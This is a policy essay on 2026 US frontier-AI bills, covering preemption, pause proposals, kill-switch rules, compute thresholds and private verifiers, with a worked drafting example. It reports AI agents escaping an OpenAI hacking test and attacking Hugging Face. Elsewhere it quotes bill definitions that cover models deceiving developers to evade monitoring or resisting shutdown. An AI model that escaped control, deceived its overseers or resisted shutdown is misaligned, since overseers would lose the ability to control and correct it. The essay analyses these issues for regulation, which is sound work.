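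For three years, the draft would have blocked any state law specifically aimed at developing AI models, a much wider ban than the one in the July bill. If Congress had done nothing by then, the states would have regained their powers, and developers who wanted to keep the ban would have had to bargain for its renewal. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the transparency and audit duties would also have expired, while Trahan's office mentions an expiry only for preemption. The difference matters because, if both expired together, a deadlocked Congress would leave states free to act but no federal duties in force.

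Few people were satisfied with the draft. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year ban. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The sponsors answered in July by narrowing the ban to three subjects, but they also dropped the expiry date. (Critics still sometimes attribute the three-year limit to the FRONTIER Act, as Fiefia did in December.)

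They also left out the draft's whistleblower protection, which would have given employees their jobs back and twice their lost pay if a company retaliated. The advocacy group ARI criticized the omission. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that any member of the public can use the confidential reporting channel, so an employee could report an incident and lose their job for it.

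Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19. The new version would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, so a stricter California or New York law would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that it would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text was still unpublished.

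The new preemption clause would partly make up for the missing fallback. If the federal rules were late, California's incident reports and frameworks would still be due, so companies that wanted a single national standard would have less to gain from delay. But someone would have to decide which law is stricter. If a state required faster reports but weaker audits, a judge would have to choose whether to compare the laws duty by duty or as a whole.

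### A pause until an agency exists

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Official delay leaves developers with fewer duties under the FRONTIER Act, but under the Sanders-Casar bill it would prolong the pause, so the companies would become the strongest supporters of a new agency.

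That incentive works only if companies believe the pause would last. Investors, customers and the military would press the government to postpone the pause, as it repeatedly postponed the REAL ID deadline. Supporters can answer that the pause would stop new development and need not switch off existing services, so it would disrupt far fewer people. Whether that is true depends on what counts as advanced development.

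The condition for ending the pause also needs care. An agency can exist legally long before it can regulate. The consumer bureau, for example, had no director for its first six months. If an agency's mere existence ended the pause, a hostile president could appoint a head and let development resume with no rules in place. A stronger condition would be a final safety rule that met minimum requirements in the statute. But then an agency opposed to AI development could prolong the pause just by never finishing the rule.

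The definition of superintelligence is also a problem. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Existing models already help with AI research, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. If a model had to meet every criterion, the ban might not cover anything yet, but a looser test could cover products already on sale. Congress would do better to specify in the statute which criteria a model must meet than to leave the question to a judge.

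### What Congress did after the Hugging Face attack

The July break-in was what people in AI policy call a warning shot, an incident serious enough to create an opening for legislation but short of catastrophe. AI agents got out of an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, and members of Congress introduced two of the main bills two days later. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, called the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The FRONTIER Act was already in preparation, so the attack helps explain its supporters' arguments more than its contents.

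It would probably have required a report on the attack, because it counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a reportable incident and also covers models that a company uses only internally. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) the same day. Their bill might not have covered the attack, which began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and applies to systems offered to other people.

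Lieu's bill would require the Department of Homeland Security, within 90 days, to write rules making companies keep the ability to shut down their systems. The department could also order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and companies that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill could conflict with the FRONTIER Act if Congress passed both as written, because the FRONTIER Act would invalidate any other federal order based on imminent catastrophic risk unless the law behind that order expressly referred to section 8.

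Other members proposed liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Such suits need no rulemaking, but they come only after the damage is done.

None of these bills moved quickly. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved eleven other bills from the June package in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. That week, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

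On September 29 President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord instead. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, according to an Associated Press report from that month. These promises resemble some of the FRONTIER Act's duties, but the accord is voluntary. No one can enforce it in court, and a company could abandon it without waiting for Congress or an agency to act.

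The November elections changed who will write the next bill. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily in their choice, though the question combined AI model safety with local worries about electricity and land. The new Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and a bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

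As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, but it had passed one on AI's power supply. On December 3 Trump signed a permitting bill under which federal regulators will require new data centers to plan to pay for their extra electricity demand or build their own supply, according to Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*. Senators from both parties had introduced it on September 30 (Congressional Research Service, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026*, 2026), so it became law in about nine weeks. A divided Congress could still legislate quickly when both parties and the president wanted a bill. The FRONTIER Act also had sponsors from both parties, but by then they disagreed about preemption.

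## Drafting an AI law after a serious incident: a worked example

Suppose that in April 2027 thieves copy the weights of a leading developer's newest model (the numbers it learned in training, which are enough to run it) and use the model to break into the computer systems of several hundred hospitals. Few patients die, but hospitals cancel operations for a week, and Congress has perhaps three months to pass a bill. The table outlines one such bill, signed on July 1, 2027. It illustrates how the choices fit together and is not a recommendation. Its dates and amounts are invented unless a source appears beside them. CAISI is the Commerce Department's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

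| Clause | Outline of the text | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incidents | Report a serious incident within 72 hours, by email, to CAISI and the attorney general of each affected state | August 2027 |
| 2. Weights | Two people approve every transfer of unpublished weights; keep a log of all access for two years | September 2027 |
| 3. Framework | Publish the dangers tested for, the limits at which the developer will hold a model back, and its safeguards; give 60 days' notice before weakening any of them | October 2027 |
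| 4. Access | Give evaluators 20 working days with each new model before release or wide internal use | October 2027 |
| 5. Rules | CAISI sets test methods, security levels and a definition of acceptable risk | Due March 1, 2028 |
| 6. Fallback | Whenever no final rule is in effect, an outside evaluator must confirm in writing that the promised safeguards work before a model goes into use | March 1, 2028 |
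| 7. Coverage | Groups that spent over $1 billion on AI development last year, or trained a model with over 10^26 operations; CAISI may move both lines up or down | July 2027 |
| 8. Money | Each covered developer pays CAISI 0.1 percent of its AI development spending | October 2027 |
| 9. Enforcers | US and state attorneys general; awards for whistleblowers; state law yields only to a final federal rule | July 2027 |
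| 10. Review | An expert panel reports and Congress must vote; the Act continues if the vote fails | 2031 |

### Duties that start without a rule

The strongest alternative to clause 1 is to let the agency build a secure reporting system first, since early reports can describe weaknesses useful to attackers. The FRONTIER Act takes that approach, but if the system never opens, the Act's 72-hour duty might never take effect. The draft instead keeps the first report short (what happened, when, and whom to call) and lets the developer deliver sensitive details in person.

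The draft takes its list of incidents from the US House of Representatives text of the same bill: theft of or tampering with model weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. In the bill, deception counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer would decide whether it does. The draft drops that condition, even though this will lead to some unnecessary reports.

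For clause 2, Congress could instead require "reasonable security", which would cover attacks nobody has thought of yet. The specific steps, two signatures and a log, would probably not stop a foreign intelligence service, but a developer can follow them within weeks and an investigator can easily check them. The draft makes them a minimum and leaves stricter levels to CAISI. It exempts weights that a developer has deliberately published, because nobody can secure those.

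Clause 3 lets a developer choose its own limits, so it could choose lenient ones or abandon them later. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. The 60 days' notice would give critics time to object but couldn't stop the change.

A legal standard of safety would go further. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Regulators and third parties would watch closely how developers applied the principles, while the government urgently built up its own expertise and added more rules over time. This advice rests on seven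 assumptions:

- the risks are changing quickly and poorly understood;
- many safety practices are still immature;
- developers are best placed to improve them;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators lack expertise and information;
- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules;
- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

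Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. The hospital attack would make it harder to trust developers to lead on safety, but regulators would still lack expertise. The larger difficulty is that principles need close supervision, which an administration can withdraw. The draft therefore requires developers to keep catastrophic risk "acceptably low, as CAISI defines that term by rule", but doesn't rely on this principle in the first year.

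The main alternative to clause 4 is to require developers to get a license before releasing a model. Licensing would give the agency far more power over a reluctant company, but an understaffed agency could hold up every release, and one friendly to the industry could approve everything. Under the draft, CAISI can't block a release. If it sends no evaluators within ten days, the developer must give the same access to an outside evaluator with no financial stake in the company.

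### The rules and the fallback

Clause 5 lets CAISI set the details that will become outdated fastest. Congress could write the tests into the Act, where a new administration could not change them, but a test that identifies dangerous models in 2027 may be useless by 2029. One agency writes the rules because the Dodd-Frank rules that agencies had to write jointly took longest. Under the Congressional Review Act, the next Congress could cancel rules issued after a certain point in the summer of 2028, so the deadline is a few months earlier, in March.

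The fallback in clause 6 would apply if CAISI were late with its rule, a court struck the rule down, or Congress canceled it. It would also treat every small update to a model as a new model, which would irritate developers and give them a reason to want a rule that separated minor changes from major ones. CAISI could waive the fallback once, for up to a year, if there were too few evaluators. The 1984 hazardous waste law allowed a similar delay, and the EPA finished its rules on time for wastes that the law would otherwise have banned.

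A pause on new training until the rules existed would put more pressure on industry than the fallback, but it would also be much easier to persuade Congress to suspend it. Developers could tolerate the fallback for two years, though it would delay each model by some weeks.

### Whom the law covers

The simplest coverage clause would use training compute alone. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), treat such a threshold as an initial filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says these thresholds are popular mainly because they easily, if imperfectly, identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. But two trends soon make a fixed threshold wrong in opposite ways.

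The first trend is efficiency. If developers need a third as much compute each year for the same performance, then after three years they can match a model that took 10^26 operations with

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, then after three years developers would need only 10^26 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 operations to train a model as dangerous as the one in the hospital attack. Such a model could fall far below the compute threshold.

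Nobody knows the true rate at which training compute requirements fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates into a central figure of about 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate behind that figure comes from a few openly available models and concerns the compute needed to run a model, not the compute needed to train one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds yearly reductions in training compute from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but it calls the method quite unreliable.

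| Yearly improvement | Basis | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Low end, Tadepalli | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 2.5-fold | Central figure, Tadepalli | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | Within the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | Top of the same range | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | Median, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.0 × 10^23 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 300, so Congress could not sensibly write an automatic yearly adjustment into the Act. Progress is also uneven. An earlier estimate put the gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds from its experiments that the gain for very small models could be only 20-fold. At 2023 levels of compute, a single design change, the switch to the transformer architecture that modern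 language models use, accounts for 72 percent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. An index based on the average would rise too fast in most years and much too slowly in a few.

The other trend is growth in the largest training runs, which use about five times as much compute each year. After three years, the largest run would use 125 times as much compute, and a model at the old threshold would be unremarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted two publicly available models above 10^26 operations in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Its data cover only notable models, so the true number could be higher.

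They also tested a relative threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But because the threshold rises with the largest run, it also becomes easier to build a capable model without being covered. If the largest run grows from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^28 operations in three years, the threshold rises to 1.25 × 10^27. If training also becomes three times as efficient each year, a developer could by then reproduce the original 10^26-operation model with about 1/340 of the threshold compute.

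| Test | In its favor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training starts | Drifts, and ignores compute used to run the model |
| Spending | Changes slowly and appears in company accounts | Misses dangerous models that are cheap to build |
| Revenue | Easy to audit, and spares startups | Misses rich laboratories that sell little |
| Capability | Closest to the actual danger | Tests are disputed, and developers may avoid looking |

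Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating companies instead of models. A law would apply to any company that spent more than, say, $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development. It could address risks that don't come from any single model, such as careless vetting of new employees or the theft of a secret training method.

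They also show that compute is hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run, or keep training a model after release, and drafters would have to specify whether each of these counts. The FRONTIER Act settles part of this by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The deeper problem is that a capable model can fall below a compute threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding by spending longer on each answer, but it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold.

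Companies could try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think existing tests of common control would catch this, especially with so few firms to watch. Ball and Ramakrishnan have no good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers. A capability test could reach those developers, and the Center for Data Innovation wants CAISI to write a capability-based definition and keep it current. But such a test would give companies a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would make them subject to the law.

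The draft combines these approaches. High spending or high compute brings a whole corporate group under all the duties. If CAISI's tests show that a smaller developer's model has a dangerous capability listed in the Act, the developer only has to report incidents and secure the model's weights. The developer gains nothing by avoiding tests, because the government runs them. These duties would help little if the model's weights were already public.

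CAISI can also raise or lower the thresholds, whereas the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act could only raise them. If CAISI wanted in 2030 to cover every model as capable as one at the 2027 threshold, and accepted the threefold estimate, it would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, so the new threshold could cover several hundred, most of them harmless by then. The draft lets CAISI set a lower threshold for incident reports than for evaluator access. An increase lapses after two years unless CAISI renews it with published reasons, but a decrease stays in force until CAISI changes it.

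### Private verifiers

Congress can also use independent verification, which avoids the choice between statutory detail and agency rules. The statute sets the goal, private organizations work out how to test whether developers meet it, and the agency licenses those organizations. The advocacy group Fathom argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science advances, and that the government can revoke the license of any verifier whose work fails in practice. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards written into law.

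The case for licensed verifiers is good because they can pay engineers more than the civil service can and can change a test without months of notice and comment. The FRONTIER Act would require each applicant for a verifier's license to explain how its methods will keep pace with new technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if the methods became obsolete. A verifier would also lose its license if the models it approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

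The main danger is that the developer picks and pays the verifier, much as bond issuers paid the agencies that gave toxic mortgage bonds triple-A ratings. The bill has conflict-of-interest rules, but a company could still hire the most lenient licensed verifier. Injured people could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This limit would attract new verifiers by lowering their risk, but it would leave the threat of losing their licenses as the main check on them. A regulator could hardly revoke a license if there were only two or three verifiers.

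The bill also requires verifiers to make a political judgment, because it defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A testing laboratory can estimate how often safeguards fail, but it has no special authority to decide how many deaths a medical breakthrough would justify.

Under the draft, CAISI would define acceptable risk, assign verifiers at random and pay them a fixed fee that it collects from developers. The strongest alternative is to let developers choose their own verifiers, as companies choose their financial auditors. That would be faster and would let verifiers specialize. Random assignment seems safer while the market is small and nobody can yet tell good verifiers from those that go easy on developers. Until CAISI licenses verifiers, outside evaluators would do the work under clause 6.

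Dean Ball has proposed another private model, in which licensed private standards bodies would face few restrictions on their methods. *Liability for Misuse of Models* notes that he sees this as a transitional arrangement. Lawfare describes an industry self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind every frontier developer, subject to appeal to a government supervisor and then the courts. Critics fear that industry would capture it or that it would produce stifling rules. A single organization would be easier to supervise than several competing verifiers, but if industry captured it, no rival could expose the problem.

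### Money, enforcers and review

If five developers each spent $20 billion a year, clause 8 would raise $100 million, the amount the June 2026 discussion draft would have authorized for CAISI. The clause provides the money every quarter without a request from the director, because the consumer bureau's acting director nearly emptied that bureau's accounts by not requesting funds. Yearly appropriations would give Congress more control, and the CFTC's budget grew faster under them than the consumer bureau's funding cap did. But an unpopular new agency might not get an adequate budget to start with.

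Clause 9 lets any state attorney general sue, and the state does not have to opt in first. States revived some of the cases that the consumer bureau abandoned in 2025, although a single federal enforcer would apply the law more consistently. Whistleblowers would receive a share of the penalties that either a state or the federal government collected, so they would not depend on one agency's willingness to act.

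The main alternative to clause 10 is Romano's sunset, which would do more to remove mistakes made in a hurry. But under a five-year sunset, Dodd-Frank would have expired under a Congress whose majority had opposed it. The draft instead requires a vote, and the law stays in force if the vote fails.

### Testing the draft

A hostile administration would be the hardest test of the Act. Suppose that in 2029 a new director of CAISI stops testing models and the US attorney general stops bringing cases. Developers would still have to provide reports, access logs and frameworks, and the states could sue. The director could also issue a weak final rule to displace both the fallback and state law. To prevent this, the Act would let a rule displace them only if it required outside testing of every new covered model. But a state would have to prove in court that a rule didn't meet this condition, which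 could take years.

An administration could also be hostile to the developers. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases using unspecified criteria. The draft gives officials no new power to do this, but it doesn't take away any power they already use. The FRONTIER Act goes further by making its emergency orders the only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

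Leaving the agency unfunded would do less damage, because outside evaluators could replace CAISI's own. But the fee is a budget item, so a simple Senate majority could cut it through reconciliation. The administration could also leave jobs unfilled and the money unspent. Developers would still send incident reports, but perhaps nobody in Washington would read them, so the states also receive copies.

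The government could lose in court in several ways. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* examines how an agency's definition might fare now that courts no longer defer to it. The major questions doctrine also requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. The draft puts the original thresholds in the Act and expressly lets CAISI change them, so if a judge rejected a new threshold, the old one would return. Clause 3 is the draft's weak point because a developer could argue that being made to publish a safety framework violates its freedom of speech. If the developer won, the fallback would also lose much of its content, because the evaluator has to check the safeguards promised in that framework. Congress could reduce the damage by letting developers file frameworks confidentially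 if a court blocked publication.

The draft would handle some technical shifts better than others. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that the industry has been relatively easy for regulators to follow because training ever-larger models took huge amounts of chips and energy. If progress came from other methods, the compute line would matter less, but the spending line would still cover the largest companies. A small team with a cheap, dangerous method would escape both lines until CAISI tested its model, perhaps after release.

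AI systems might also speed up AI research itself. In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, this sustains an acceleration without more computing power or staff, though Tadepalli warns that the figure is not a probability. The speed of efficiency gains accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in that result, more than any other input. If AI did sustain an acceleration, efficiency could change faster than CAISI could revise a rule. The draft could help by requiring developers to report each year how much compute they need to reach a fixed test score. CAISI would also need that figure to set the thresholds.

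Industry pressure would probably grow once people had forgotten the hospital incident. Evaluators and verifiers would defend the Act because it gave them paid work, though they might also defend its mistakes. As AI development became more expensive, more companies would cross the $1 billion threshold and have a reason to complain. CAISI could raise the threshold without an amendment to the statute. But nothing in the draft could stop Congress from changing "$1 billion" to "$50 billion" in a spending bill that it had to pass that week, much as it removed most of the swaps ban in 2014.

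### The objection that AI changes too fast

The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) calls the idea of a "future-proof" AI law an illusion, because a definition that looks broad in 2025 may be irrelevant two years later. It recommends a law with built-in ways to track its effects and revise its rules, since a pause would only delay rigid ones. Someone more pessimistic might conclude that Congress should either pass a short law giving an agency wide powers or wait.

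The European Union's experience partly supports the objection. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it regulated AI mainly by use. ChatGPT, released the following year, had no single use. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) argues that the usual story, that the chatbot took the negotiators by surprise, is incomplete. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models before the Act passed. But they were lucky with the timing. If the 2021 text had already been law, adding those duties would have required an amendment.

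But some parts of an AI law age faster than others. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, which is skeptical of such laws, recommends separating stable principles from operating rules that can change quickly. In the draft, 10^26 operations could be a poor measure within three years, and the two-signature rule might seem old-fashioned in five. A duty to tell the authorities within 72 hours that someone has stolen a dangerous system would make sense for as long as companies build such systems. Even that duty could become outdated if AI systems no longer had weights to steal, so the Act defines weights as "any information sufficient to reproduce the system".

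Delegation doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an agency can write a rule for today's technology and then neglect it for ten years. It can update the rule faster than Congress can amend a law, but only if it has staff who understand how the technology has changed and a director who wants to act. The first four clauses set fixed duties for the years when the agency has neither.
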